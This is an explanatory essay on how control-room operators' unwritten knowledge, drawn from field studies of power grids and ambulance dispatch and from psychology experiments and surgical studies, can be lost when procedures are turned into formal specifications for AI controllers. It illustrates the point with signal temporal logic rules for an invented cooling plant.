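Von Meier (2002) argues in *Occupational Cultures as a Challenge to Technological Innovation* that operators and engineers can disagree about automation even when they agree on the facts. The paper draws on 56 interviews with 71 people at six electricity companies, five in the United States and one in Germany. Most interviewees were operators and engineers working on distribution, the local networks that deliver power to customers. Von Meier had also visited seven power stations in earlier research, two of them for several weeks.

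Engineers generally understood the grid as a set of components that obey known rules. If two transformers had the same rating, their models treated them as identical. Operators thought about individual machines, and knew that one transformer might run hotter than another with the same rating, or that one relay might trip slightly faster than another at the same setting. One operator called the network a "live, undulating organism". Operators expected equipment to behave as it had before, even when analysis suggested otherwise, and assumed that any action might have effects elsewhere that nobody had predicted.

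Engineers and operators each pictured the network in a way that suited their work. Engineers have to simplify a network to design it and can easily ignore surplus data, whereas operators in a storm have to act before they have all the facts, and surplus data takes up their attention. Engineers therefore tended to favour technology that offered more speed, precision, information and control. Operators preferred equipment that was stable and easy to understand, gave accurate readings and stayed within limits without constant adjustment. Several operators followed some version of the motto "When in doubt, don't touch anything."

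These preferences led to different judgements of remote switching, which lets an operator use a control room computer to open or close a switch miles away. Engineers could point to a device's specifications and its record. Operators worried that the screen might show a switch as open when it was closed, and that a repair crew might then touch a live line. At least one person in every shift that von Meier interviewed had witnessed, or been partly responsible for, a death or severe injury. At one company, an operator was still sending someone to the substation to work a switch by hand three years after the remote system arrived.

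Operators distrusted records too. One interviewee with 25 years in the industry said a database is "never more than 85% accurate and updated". The figure is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but inaccurate records are a serious problem for formal verification because a plant model may take its components' properties from such a database.

Operators in a more recent study also lacked information, but for a different reason. For *Habits Over Routines* (2022), Silvast, Virtanen and Abram interviewed 12 operators and observed control rooms for about 20 hours at an electricity distribution company in the north of England in 2019. Power there used to flow in one direction, from large stations to customers. Wind turbines and other local generators now send it both ways, and the company's information system did not predict these flows. Engineers in the control room had gone back to doing electrical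 calculations themselves to make sure they could safely isolate part of the network.

Operators can also be wrong to distrust the records. At the Brazilian plant, the paperwork showed that a boiler was ready for use, but an operator had heard about a scaffold beside it and decided to start the backup boiler, which the previous shift had not tested. The backup failed to start. Half an hour later, after going to look, the operator reported that the scaffold was no reason not to run the first boiler, so the paperwork had been right. In this case the doubt only caused a delay. If an engineer had written "do not use a boiler with a scaffold beside it" into a specification, that would have created an excess rule.

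### Leaving a margin

Some operators knew that a particular piece of equipment could not take its official load. One of von Meier's interviewees described a stretch of wire that was thinner than the records showed, because the installers had run out of the right size. Staff who knew this kept the load lower. A controller that used the official limit could overload the wire while satisfying its specification. However intelligent it was, it could not discover the thinner wire without a clue from some sensor or record.

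This evidence has held up better than some of the interviewees' other objections to computers. In 2002, operators most feared automation by expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied in advance. They doubted that anyone could program one to deal with a firestorm or a car full of children under a fallen line. That objection is weaker now because a modern AI model can interpret a much wider range of reports, but the model still has to receive them.

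Margins can also apply to a whole system. In *The Interactional Affordances of Technology*, Martin, Bowers and Wastell studied an ambulance control centre that served about 2.5 million people in a British city region. They spent about 40 person-days there, mostly between April and October 1996, watching four dispatchers and two supervisors at a time manage between 30 and 70 ambulances. For each emergency, the computer highlighted the nearest free ambulance. Dispatchers often accepted the suggestion, but they sent an ambulance from further away if using the nearest one would leave a district without cover.

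The right margin depended on more than distance. Dispatchers considered whether a crew was overdue for a meal, about to finish its shift or just back from a harrowing accident. They also considered roadworks, the equipment on board and which side of a motorway an accident was on. The weight of each factor changed from hour to hour. A tired crew could rest if others were free, but had to go if a serious crash happened nearby and no one else could reach it. Martin and colleagues thought it would be negligent to accept the computer's choice every time.

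They were also sceptical of fully automatic dispatch, partly because their list of relevant factors kept growing. That is a good reason not to expect a complete set of rules for choosing the best ambulance, but a weaker argument against a safety specification, which could set minimum cover for each district and leave the choice of ambulance open. Even then, someone would have to decide when a crash is serious enough to justify going below the minimum.

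### Knowing when to act and when to wait

Slow equipment can protect people even if no written rule requires the delay. Before remote switching, an operator telephoned a field worker, explained the next step and waited while the worker carried it out. Remote control removed the wait. "It used to be that you had time to think between switching things," one of von Meier's interviewees complained. Another, who had made an error with a switch wrongly believed to be open, admitted that "my fingers were faster than my mind."

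The phone call had also provided a second person to check the instruction, and someone on site who might notice damaged equipment. Because the old way of working already included a pause, a check and an inspection, manuals did not need to require them. An engineer could therefore turn every step of the old switching procedure into formal rules and still lose these protections, especially if the controller could carry out the whole sequence in a second.

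The new system also put pressure on operators to act. During the first year of remote monitoring at one company, head office staff watching the data called the control room to demand that operators relieve heavily loaded equipment. In the second year, a supervisor told the operators to ignore these calls. Von Meier explains that operators saw every unnecessary switching action as a chance to make a mistake. A specification that penalised every brief inefficiency would push a controller towards the kind of switching that the supervisor resisted.

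Ambulance dispatchers had a different timing problem when doctors asked them to take patients to hospital within one to four hours, or sometimes longer. Sending ambulances to these patients during a quiet spell seemed efficient, but it could leave too few if emergency calls suddenly came in. Dispatchers could meet the doctor's deadline either by sending an ambulance right away or by waiting, so they could not decide when to send one from the deadline alone.

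Researchers disagree about how much of the work depends on this sort of judgement. Emery Roe and Paul Schulman studied the control room of California's grid operator, which must balance electricity supply and demand from moment to moment, and reported in a 2004 paper with colleagues that "inventiveness is often in evidence". Silvast and colleagues argue that invention is necessary when the situation is volatile and operators must react just in time, but that in other conditions it may be against the rules. They caution against reading Roe and Schulman's work as a claim that operators constantly make up the rules.

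The control rooms of the English company they studied dealt with maintenance and repairs, including about 20 planned outages a day, and the company did not have to balance supply and demand. Established routines mattered more there than improvisation. Operators stressed that they followed strict rules. They also welcomed software that automatically restored power after about 70 per cent of faults within three minutes, after which an interruption has regulatory consequences for the company. One said of it, "when it works it is superb".

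The contrast with von Meier's interviewees is encouraging for automation, but the two studies covered different things. The English software had a narrow task and operators could watch it work, whereas many of von Meier's interviewees were judging systems they had never used. Even at the English company, staff had to do some switching by hand, and faults in the automated equipment were common.

### Coordinating by talk and overhearing

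Control room staff learn a lot from conversations that are not addressed to them. In the ambulance centre, a supervisor announced "I've got that Moss-way job" to a colleague who was facing the other way. The colleague glanced back, which was enough for both to know that the supervisor was handling the call. Another time, a dispatcher nudged a neighbour for help with a crew that could not find its way to a road accident. A third dispatcher joined in unasked, a supervisor offered suggestions from behind, and the neighbour eventually took over the call.

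Martin and colleagues found that this help was a normal part of the job. Each dispatcher looked after an area, but staff expected one another to notice when a colleague was overloaded, and managers could reprimand someone who did not. Large shared screens helped by showing everyone how many ambulances were busy. The centre also had an electronic map of every vehicle's position, and one of its main uses was to impress visitors. Staff usually kept it turned away from them because it took too long to search.

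The centre consistently beat its official targets, which included reaching half of emergencies within eight minutes and 95 per cent within 14, so its working practices were probably at least adequate. These results do not show that overhearing was responsible, because the researchers had no comparable centre where staff worked in silence. The practice also had drawbacks, as people shouted at busy times, workers complained about the noise, and dispatchers sometimes missed a colleague's request for help.

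Staff in other control rooms coordinate differently. John Hughes and colleagues at Lancaster University found that air traffic control assistants created a "protective cocoon" around each controller, so that the controller had everything to hand. Ambulance dispatchers had no such cocoon and constantly intervened in each other's work. Christian Heath and Paul Luff described two people on the London Underground who coordinated almost without interrupting each other. Martin and colleagues suggest that this was easier with two people, because a gesture could only be meant for the other. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a rule about who informs whom in one control room will apply in another.

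Formal protocols cover some of this talk. When an English control room operator spoke to a field engineer by telephone, they followed a script and repeated details back to each other, because disconnecting the wrong part of the network could electrocute someone. This would be fairly easy to write as a rule, such as "do not operate the switch until the engineer has repeated its number". Silvast and colleagues cite Petter Almklov's research on a space operations control room for the point that control rooms have to combine formal and informal systems of accountability.

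A rule for overhearing would be harder to write, because nobody plans it. Operators told von Meier that working silently at terminals made it harder for a team to stay aware of what everyone was doing. An AI controller could make this worse by taking over tasks that people used to discuss aloud. It would also miss whatever staff say to each other in the room, unless its designers gave it a way to receive that information.

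### What field studies cannot show

These studies cover few workplaces, seldom chosen to be representative. Von Meier selected companies mainly for convenience and access, and found most interviewees through other interviewees, so they may agree with each other more than a random sample would. The English company let Silvast's group interview each worker only once, and its security rules limited them to written notes. Carvalho's group picked the periods when crews were busiest, which is sensible for finding problems but gives little evidence of how often they occur.

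Observers can easily miss rare events. Suppose the invented plant stops and restarts pump B about once a month, at unpredictable times. An observer would have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing this in 24 hours and about a 24 per cent chance in 200 hours. An unwritten ban is even harder to observe. If operators never open a certain valve in cold weather, an observer sees nothing unusual.

The method also suits some control rooms better than others. Roth and colleagues recommend it for open workplaces where people reveal their reasoning as they talk, and they name nuclear control rooms as a good example. *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* (Su and Yurcik, 2005) reports that a water treatment plant typically has only one or two operators running it day to day. Someone working alone may make equally skilled judgements silently. None of the field studies described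 here took place in a waterworks or a data centre's cooling plant, so applying their findings there involves some guesswork.

It is also very hard to show that an unwritten practice prevents accidents. Serious accidents are rare, and a company can't stop half its crews from using their experience to compare results. Von Meier acknowledged that operators' contribution to performance is usually unknown because there is no feasible way to test it experimentally. The closest evidence in that paper comes from an earlier comparison of nuclear plants in several countries. Plants with excellent safety records deliberately maintained both operators' and engineers' ways of thinking and used both to solve problems. But well-run plants probably do many other things well too, which could also explain their safety records.

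Observers may also come to sympathise with the people they watch. This is partly intentional, since a researcher who dismissed operators as careless would learn little about their reasons, but it can affect the conclusions. Carvalho and colleagues argue that the Brazilian crews' improvisations should not count as violations, even when they broke plant procedures, because the designers had not anticipated those situations. The cooling circuit case supports this view, but the instrument tests do not, because the procedure covered that situation and required the crew to wait until the reactor was cold.

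## What operators leave out when they are interviewed

Watching a control room for 200 hours is slow and expensive, so engineers usually interview the operators instead. An interview can cover decades of experience in an afternoon, including faults that no observer was there to see. But operators leave things out, sometimes because they can't put what they know into words or can't recall it when the question is too general. They could easily explain other practices, but they choose not to mention them or aren't asked. These problems need different remedies. For example, a promise of anonymity may help when an operator is hiding a shortcut, but not when the operator no longer notices taking it.

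### The sugar factory experiments

*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments that used simple computer simulations to test whether people can control a process without being able to explain it. In one simulation, people managed a sugar factory. On each turn they chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory produced, and tried to bring the output to a target and keep it there.

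Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation behind the factory:

*P*ₜ = 2*W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁ + noise

*P*ₜ is the output on turn *t* in thousands of tons, *P*ₜ₋₁ is the output on the turn before, and *W*ₜ is the workforce in hundreds. Output and workforce both run from 1 to 12, and the program replaces any result outside that range with the nearest limit. On about two thirds of turns, the noise moves the output one step up or down.

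Because the equation subtracts the previous output, the same workforce produces different amounts on different turns. If the factory has just made 6,000 tons and the target is 9,000, hiring 900 workers, which seems sensible, produces 12,000 tons. Keeping 900 workers next turn brings output back to 6,000, and without noise it would alternate between these two figures forever. A better rule is to average the last output and the target, in thousands of tons, and hire that many hundred workers, which here means 750. The program accepts only whole hundreds, but 700 workers produce 8,000 tons and 800 produce 10,000, and the experimenters counted both as on target.

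With practice, people became significantly better at controlling the simulations but no better at answering written questions about them. When the experimenters explained how the system worked, people answered more questions correctly, but they controlled it better only if they also had to talk while doing the task. Talking without the explanation made no difference.

The participants' descriptions of their methods were not much use either. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, report that many protested they were "unable to put it into words". Others wrote that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the sugar level, which is true but would not help anyone run the factory.

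Dienes and Berry also review two attempts to measure how much such descriptions leave out. Stanley and colleagues had learners write complete instructions after every ten turns, then gave the instructions to new people. The instructions helped only if the learner had written them about 40 turns after getting better at the task. McGeorge and Burton turned learners' stated methods into computer programs where possible. Only about a third of the learners had described a method that performed at least as well as they had themselves.

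### What the participants had learned

Many psychologists took these results as evidence of a separate, unconscious kind of learning. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, disagreed. They argued that a test of awareness has to cover the same knowledge that people use in the task and be sensitive enough to detect everything they are aware of. The sugar factory questions may have met neither requirement.

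People may have learned to run the factory by remembering particular cases, such as what worked the last time output was 8,000 tons. Someone with enough of these memories could run it reasonably well and still fail a test on its general principles. They might be fully aware of every case but have no general rule to report.

There is good evidence that people relied on cases they had met. Marescaux and colleagues asked participants how many workers they would hire in specific situations. Participants did better when the situation came from their own session and had the same target, and poorly when the experimenters had made it up. If they had handled a situation correctly before, they gave the same answer 57 per cent of the time. In a later study by Dienes and Fahey, people did no better than chance in situations they had not met.

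Remembering cases may also explain an odd result from the original experiments, in which people who controlled the system better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Buchner and colleagues pointed out that a good controller keeps the factory close to its target and so sees fewer of its other states than a poor controller does. In their experiment with 38 students, those who had seen a wider range of situations in the second half of the task spent fewer turns on target (a correlation of −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (0.37). In a second experiment, however, people who had to aim for three different targets saw more situations than people with only one target, but answered fewer questions correctly.

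The students' skill was also modest. In the second block of 30 turns, they were on target about nine times. Buchner and colleagues simulated a manager who always hired 900 workers, and this manager averaged 10.3. Five of the students said it was important to keep the workforce at about 900, but this rule would not have helped them with the questionnaire. Some of the knowledge the students supposedly couldn't put into words may therefore have been a crude rule that the questions didn't cover.

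Whether or not any of this knowledge was unconscious, people answered poorly when asked how the system works, and better when asked what they would do in a particular situation, provided they had met that situation. This is a problem for anyone writing a formal specification, because skilled operators keep a plant within a narrow range of conditions and so may know least about the conditions outside that range, which a new controller might enter.

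The problem may be smaller in real plants than in the experiments. The participants had perhaps an hour with an equation that behaves confusingly, while operators have years of experience and some training in how their plant works. The 40-turn delay that Stanley and colleagues found also suggests that people can become able to explain a skill some time after they acquire it.

### Operators thinking aloud

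*Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974) studied a more realistic job, sharing electricity among five steel-making furnaces. The steelworks paid heavy penalties if it used more than its limit in any half-hour, but it made less steel if it used too little. Experienced operators and university students thought aloud while running a simulation of the job. They took only nine or ten control actions an hour, so a record of the actions alone revealed little about how they made decisions.

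Their speech revealed much more. When power use was too high, experienced operators first considered whether a furnace was about to enter a stage that needed less. If so, they could leave the controls alone. A log would show a high reading and no response, which an engineer might mistake for inattention. The recordings also helped explain errors. For example, an operator might plan to cut the power when one furnace changed stage, then go ahead even though a change at another furnace had made the cut unnecessary.

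The operators said very little about their strategy. They mentioned furnaces, stages and readings, but rarely explained why they had turned from one to another. Bainbridge had to work this out by trial and error, looking for the smallest set of variables that could account for the order in which they did things. Researchers who recorded operators starting up thermal power stations had a similar problem. The operators described what they knew about the state of the plant, but said very little about how they had reached those conclusions.

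Putting knowledge into words can also distort it. Duncan and Praetorius (1987), who collected fault-diagnosis rules from process operators, warned that one distortion comes from having to say things one after another. Suppose an operator recognises a leak from the pattern of four dials seen together. In an interview, the operator has to describe the dials one at a time, and an engineer may turn the description into a rule that checks them in that order.

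Sometimes operators cannot identify what they responded to. In the year after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, a research team watched operators handle faults in a training simulator. One operator would move to the reactor displays when they became relevant, but the observers couldn't see what prompted this, and when they asked, they got only vague answers. They eventually realised that the operator was responding to a clicking sound. The control rods' positions were shown on mechanical counters, which clicked as the rods moved.

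An AI controller would not need to hear the clicks, but it may still need the operator's underlying rule of checking the reactor when the rods moved unexpectedly. An engineer who had only the operator's vague answers could not have written that rule.

### When verbal reports are reliable

Psychologists had long been suspicious of people's accounts of their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that these accounts can be good evidence if researchers collect them in the right way. In their model, people can report the information they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, but cannot directly report steps that never enter it.

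With enough practice, people stop attending to the intermediate steps of a task. Most adults who add 3 and 4, for example, remember that the answer is 7, so they have no steps to report. If they multiply 17 by 45, they may first work out that 7 times 45 is 315, and they can say so. An experienced operator may therefore have less to say about a routine start-up than a trainee who still has to think about each step.

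The timing and wording of questions also affect how reliable the answers are. Ericsson and Simon expected people to report most reliably while they were doing a task or immediately afterwards. Answers to "How did you do these tasks?" after many repetitions are much less reliable, because people may generalise from a few occasions they remember or describe how they think the task ought to be done. An operator who recites the manual in an interview may therefore sincerely believe that it describes what they do.

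Asking people for their reasons can be just as misleading. Ericsson and Simon cite research by Nisbett and Wilson in which people explaining their own behaviour were no better than outside observers at identifying which features of the situation had influenced them.

Asking about a specific event works better. In a method from the 1950s, interviewers asked pilots returning from combat to recall a time they had felt badly disoriented and describe what they had seen, heard or felt. At the invented plant, an operator is more likely to remember the twenty-minute wait if asked "What happened the last time you restarted pump B?" than if asked "How do you change over the pumps?", which may prompt a list of the steps in the manual.

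An interviewer could ask, "Do you wait before restarting pump B?" Ericsson and Simon considered answers to this sort of question weaker evidence, because people can say yes without remembering anything. Also, only an interviewer who already suspects the answer would think to ask.

This defence of verbal reports is persuasive within limits, and it explains why some of the sugar factory questions worked much better than others. But the most reliable method, thinking aloud, is difficult to use in a busy control room where operators have to talk to each other, and it captures only what happens during the recording. Researchers have rarely compared what process operators say with what they do. In those comparisons, some of the operators' reports were misleading, while others were good enough to be useful.

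### How much experts omit

Richard Clark, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, and his colleagues have tried to measure how much surgeons leave out when they describe an operation. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), they filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, which opens the airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed three other surgeons in detail and compiled a list of 46 steps, made up of 27 actions, 14 items of clinical knowledge and 5 decisions.

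On average, the experts omitted 51 per cent of the actions, 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge and 73 per cent of the decisions while teaching. They explained how to carry out only 13 per cent of the actions.

When the researchers later interviewed the same experts about the procedure, they described an average of 20 of the 46 steps (44 per cent) before any prompting. Cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interview and observation methods, raised the average to 31 steps (66 per cent).

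*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* describes a related experiment on inserting a shunt into the femoral artery, in the thigh. Descriptions from structured interviews were about 70 per cent more complete than those from free recall. The free-recall descriptions therefore contained about 59 per cent as much as the interview descriptions, so the result does not mean that the surgeons had left out 70 per cent of the procedure.

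The percentages from the airway study are rough estimates. The sample was very small, with three experts, and the list had only five decisions, so one more omission would change an expert's score by 20 percentage points. The list was also based on what other surgeons said, so it would lack any step that none of them mentioned, and the true omission rate would then be higher. But surgeons may do the operation differently, and an expert could lose marks for omitting a step they don't use. Teachers may also leave things out deliberately to avoid overwhelming their students.

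These figures do not apply directly to control rooms. A cricothyrotomy is a short manual procedure, and much of what the surgeons failed to describe was how to use their hands. Bainbridge regarded physical movement as a trivial part of controlling a slow industrial process. Plants also have detailed manuals, so an engineer can look up many of the ordinary actions without relying on anyone's memory. And control room crews often discuss problems aloud, which may help them recall their reasoning later.

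The surgeons' trouble with decisions is more relevant, because decisions are what a manual is least likely to cover fully. Interviewing several people helps, but perhaps less than expected. If three operators each independently omitted 73 per cent of the decisions, all three would omit the same 39 per cent. Operators at the same plant share training and habits, so they will probably tend to forget the same things, which would make the true figure higher.

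In both surgical studies, the researchers counted the steps that experts carry out. A safety specification also needs to cover what operators avoid, which neither study set out to measure. For example, "Never open this valve in cold weather" isn't a step in any task, so an operator could describe every task completely without mentioning it.

### What operators choose not to say

Operators may also decide not to describe a practice that they could describe clearly. Shorrock (2020) points out in *Proxies for work-as-done* that almost all attempts to understand or change work rely on substitutes for the work itself. An interview provides one such substitute, work-as-disclosed, which depends on who is asking and what the speaker expects to happen next.

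Fear of blame is an obvious reason to keep quiet. The Brazilian operators told their instructor they would be in serious trouble for departing from a procedure, so they would have had little reason to tell an engineer about times they had done so. The crew that silenced an alarm by reaching inside its rack did this in front of researchers, but might not have told someone from head office about it. Shorrock argued in *Procedures and Human Work*, a presentation to a European air traffic safety forum, that organisations must create psychological safety if they want to understand work-as-done, meaning that staff can speak openly without expecting punishment.

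Whole organisations can also withhold information. JCO's managers deliberately kept the bucket method at Tokaimura from the regulators, so interview techniques that aid memory would not have addressed the omission.

Operators may also leave things out through loyalty to colleagues. Where partners have settled into a shared routine, as at the chemical plant, anyone who describes a shortcut also implicates their partner. Removing names from the transcript offers limited protection in a plant with only a few crews, since a manager may be able to guess who was on shift.

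Some operators will want their answers to match the manual even if they have nothing to hide. Companies train and test their staff on written procedures, so a question about how to start a pump may sound like an exam question. This is more likely if the engineer has the manual open on the table during the interview. The transcript may then look like independent confirmation that the manual is right, when the operator has only repeated it.

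It is hard to tell how much operators hold back for these reasons. They don't conceal everything. The chemical workers were willing to estimate how often they departed from procedures, and one of von Meier's interviewees openly described a switching error. But both groups were talking to outside researchers and might have been less frank with their employer. A direct test would compare what operators report with what observers see the same people do. Mendoza and colleagues had only estimates, so their study can't show how much the workers held back.

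Even honest, willing operators will leave out what they aren't asked about. Shorrock notes in a presentation that organisations investigate accidents in depth but generally ignore routine work, and interviewers may likewise ask mostly about past incidents. An interviewer who works through the manual instead will hear mainly about the tasks it covers. Checklists with fixed answers are especially risky because, as Ericsson and Simon warned, the answers won't show when the questions don't fit the way people think about a task.

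Researchers are trying to avoid some of these problems by using language models to infer expertise from records of behaviour, which do not depend on anyone's willingness to talk. But interviews remain one of the few ways to learn about precautions that do not appear in the records, such as the ban on opening a valve in cold weather. An operator could explain the ban in a sentence, but the interviewer would have to think to ask about the valve.

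## What is lost when procedures become formal rules

Even if an interviewer thought to ask about the valve, the operator would answer in ordinary language, and a verifier needs a formula to check a controller against. An engineer has to translate the answer into a formula by deciding which quantities it refers to, what their numerical limits are and when the rule applies. In doing so, the engineer can leave out things that operators take for granted. Even an exact translation can produce a dangerous rule if the operator's answer was incomplete.

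We can illustrate both problems with an invented cooling plant. AI systems have run real cooling plants in trials, but we can know every relevant fact about an invented one. It chills water for several buildings, including a clinic. A main chiller runs all the time, and operators start a standby chiller when the main one can't keep up. The manual's instruction is: "If the supply water exceeds 9 °C, start the standby chiller within 5 minutes."

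### From a sentence to a formula

Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, is a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or pressure. Its formulas combine comparisons, such as *T* > 9, with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and operators for time. G means "at every moment" and, with time in minutes, F[0,5] means "at some moment in the next five minutes".

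The engineer starts by choosing variables. The manual's sentence is about the temperature of the water, but the controller receives only a sensor's reading, so *T* must stand for the reading. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines a "designation" as an informal description of what a formal term refers to. Without a careful designation, people can easily mistake one quantity for another. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) describes a tester of NASA's Mars rovers who thought a data channel gave a counter's current value. It actually gave the highest value so far, which stayed the same when the counter went back to zero.

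The formula for "exceeds 9 °C" is *T* > 9, which holds as soon as the reading passes 9 °C, but an operator who sees the reading touch 9.1 °C for a second will probably wait to see whether it stays there. Signal temporal logic can also measure by how much a comparison holds, called its robustness. At a reading of 9.4 °C, *T* > 9 holds by 0.4 °C, so a sensor error larger than that could reverse the result.

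Translating "within 5 minutes" into the interval [0,5] preserves the deadline but also lets the controller start the chiller immediately. An operator would normally use some of the five minutes to look at other instruments. The manual did not need to require this pause, just as the old switching procedures at the electricity companies von Meier studied did not need to require the delay of a telephone call.

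The engineer also has to decide what *start* means. If it means pressing the start button, the formula has an odd consequence. G applies the rule at every moment, so while the water stays above 9 °C, the controller has to press the button at least every five minutes, even if the chiller is already running. The engineer can avoid this by making *start* true for as long as the chiller runs. The complete formula is then:

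G(*T* > 9 → F[0,5] *start*)

A reasonable formal translation of the manual's instruction is that whenever the reading is above 9 °C, the standby chiller must be running at some point in the next five minutes. But this rule would allow a controller to run the chiller for one second, switch it off for four minutes and then start it again. The manual's author had no reason to prohibit this, because no operator would do it.

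### What the formula assumes about the plant

A controller could obey this formula while the buildings overheated, for example if the sensor had failed and always read 7 °C. The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a way to analyse such cases in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave later wrote that for requirements, the environment is "the only thing" that matters. People want a cooling system to keep buildings cold, and they care about its software only because of its effect on the buildings.

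Zave and Jackson separated what people want from what a machine must do to achieve it. A requirement, *R*, is something that people want to be true in the world, such as "the buildings receive cold enough water". Domain assumptions, *D*, are facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does, such as "the sensor's reading matches the water temperature" and "running the standby chiller cools the water". The specification, *S*, describes what the machine must do with its inputs and outputs, and the chiller formula is an example. The designer's task is to show that the assumptions and the specification together imply the requirement:

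*D*, *S* ⊢ *R*

In their university lecture slides *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. Like the proof about pump B, a proof of this implication can succeed even if a statement in *D* is false or *R* is incomplete.

In a real case from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, the false statement was in *D*. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, a site used its water supply for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm so that staff would know to provide an alternative. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the alarm did not sound because water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up. The alarm met its specification, which was to sound at low pressure, but the designers had assumed that losing the supply would always lower the pressure.

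### The reading at minute 40

At the cooling plant, the operators know three things that the manual leaves out:

- The sensor reads 1.5 °C too high when the water flows slowly.
- After the standby chiller stops, it must rest for 120 minutes, because an earlier restart can damage its compressor.
- Someone must phone the clinic before the chiller starts, because the start-up briefly lowers the voltage and can interrupt medical equipment.

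Suppose the standby chiller stops at minute 0. At minute 40 the flow is low and the sensor shows 9.4 °C. An operator would subtract 1.5 °C, conclude that the water is at 7.9 °C and leave the chiller alone. A controller whose specification is the written rule must start the chiller by minute 45, which is 75 minutes too early. This risks damaging the chiller to cool water that is already cold enough.

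If the engineer learns about the rest period, it is easy to write down. Let *stop* be true at the moment the chiller stops:

G(*stop* → G[0,120] ¬*start*)

But adding this formula makes it impossible to comply at minute 40, because the written rule requires the chiller to run at some point between minutes 40 and 45, and the rest rule forbids it to run before minute 120. The same conflict arises whenever the reading goes above 9 °C in the first 115 minutes after a stop.

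A simple check for contradictions would miss this conflict, because a controller can obey both rules on a cool day, when the reading never passes 9 °C. The engineer has to check whether the controller can comply whatever the temperature does, a property called realisability. As with the two pumps on the hottest afternoons, this check finds the conflict only if the plant model includes the situation that causes it, in this case warm water soon after a stop.

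Unsatisfiable rules can also make a proof misleading. Suppose an engineer proves that every behaviour allowed by the two rules is safe. The proof succeeds even though the rules allow no behaviour at minute 40, because there is no unsafe behaviour to find among those allowed. But the controller still has to do something then, and the proof doesn't guarantee that what it does is safe.

Correcting the sensor reading removes the conflict in this case. The engineer can define a corrected temperature, *C*, which equals *T* − 1.5 at low flow and *T* otherwise, and use *C* > 9 in the written rule. At minute 40, *C* is 7.9, so no rule requires a start and the chiller can stay off. The correction needs a new flow variable and a numerical threshold for "low". Operators may never have needed that threshold if they recognise low flow from the sound of the pipes or the time of day.

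The correction could also be a mistake. The manual's author may have chosen 9 °C by watching this sensor at low flow, when the water was really at 7.5 °C. The threshold would then already account for the sensor's error, and correcting for it again would delay the chiller until the low-flow reading passed 10.5 °C. The engineer needs to know why the author chose 9 °C as well as how the sensor behaves.

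If the water really is at 9.4 °C at minute 40, the conflict returns, and someone has to decide which rule has priority. The engineer could let the rest period win by defining *rested* as true once the chiller has been off for 120 minutes:

G(*C* > 9 ∧ *rested* → F[0,5] *start*)

This protects the chiller, but the controller has no instruction for what to do while the water is warm, which could last up to two hours. The specification would need another rule for that period, such as reducing the demand for cooling or calling an operator. Whether protecting the chiller should come first depends on what the water cools, since offices can tolerate a warm hour but keeping an operating theatre cool may justify damaging the compressor. Experienced operators may not know what to do either, because they may have always run the plant so that this situation never arose.

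The phone call causes a different difficulty. The model has variables for temperatures, flows and the state of the chiller, but none for the call, so no formula can mention it, however carefully an engineer checks them. The engineer would have to add a variable such as *phoned*, give the controller a way to make the call or find out that someone had made it, and decide when the variable becomes true. If it becomes true when the controller dials, a call to an empty desk will count. If it becomes true only when the clinic agrees, an unanswered phone could hold up the chiller past its five-minute deadline, and the engineer would have to set another priority.

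These three pieces of knowledge belong in different parts of Zave and Jackson's scheme. Knowing about the sensor error corrects a domain assumption. The clinic's need for a warning is a new requirement. The rest period involves a fact about the compressor, a requirement not to damage it and a rule for the controller. An engineer who asks operators only "What rules do you follow?" may hear about the rest period but not the sensor error, because operators probably don't think of subtracting 1.5 as a rule.

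### Finding hidden assumptions by formalising them

Writing formulas can also expose assumptions that ordinary language hides. In *Knowledge engineering in the communication of information for safety critical systems*, Gurr (1997) analyses a real case in which industrial designers translated an English specification into a formal language for systems whose parts run at the same time. The system had two buffers that received data, and a "voter" that read both on request and calculated a result from their contents.

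The designers checked the model with an automated tool and found that a sequence of events they expected to trigger a safety shutdown did not always do so. They had assumed, without recording it, that the voter would read both buffers so quickly that nothing could happen in between. The English specification did not guarantee this, and peer review had missed the assumption. After examining both versions, the designers agreed that the model was right and their expectation was wrong.

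In the same translation, the designers also left out the data itself to keep the model simple, but kept the warnings for when the system failed to handle data. As a result, the model never produced the output that the system existed to provide. Gurr's diagram of the model's inputs and outputs made the omission obvious.

This is good evidence that formalising a specification is worthwhile even if nobody completes a proof. But the tool could find the timing problem only because the designers had written down their expectation as one of eight safety properties. At the cooling plant, a tool would find the conflict at minute 40 only after someone had told the engineer about the rest period.

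### How often specifications cause failures

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving control systems for its booklet *Out of control* (2003). FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44 per cent, or about 15 incidents. Changes after the system entered service accounted for 20 per cent, design and implementation for 15 per cent, operation and maintenance for another 15 per cent, and installation and commissioning for 6 per cent.

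The often-quoted 44 per cent figure comes from a small, old collection of cases. The analysis dates from the booklet's first edition in 1995, although HSE considered the findings still valid in 2003. HSE aimed to raise awareness with examples of preventable defects, so the cases may not represent control failures in general. "Inadequate specification" is also a broad category that could include ambiguous or incorrect requirements as well as missing ones.

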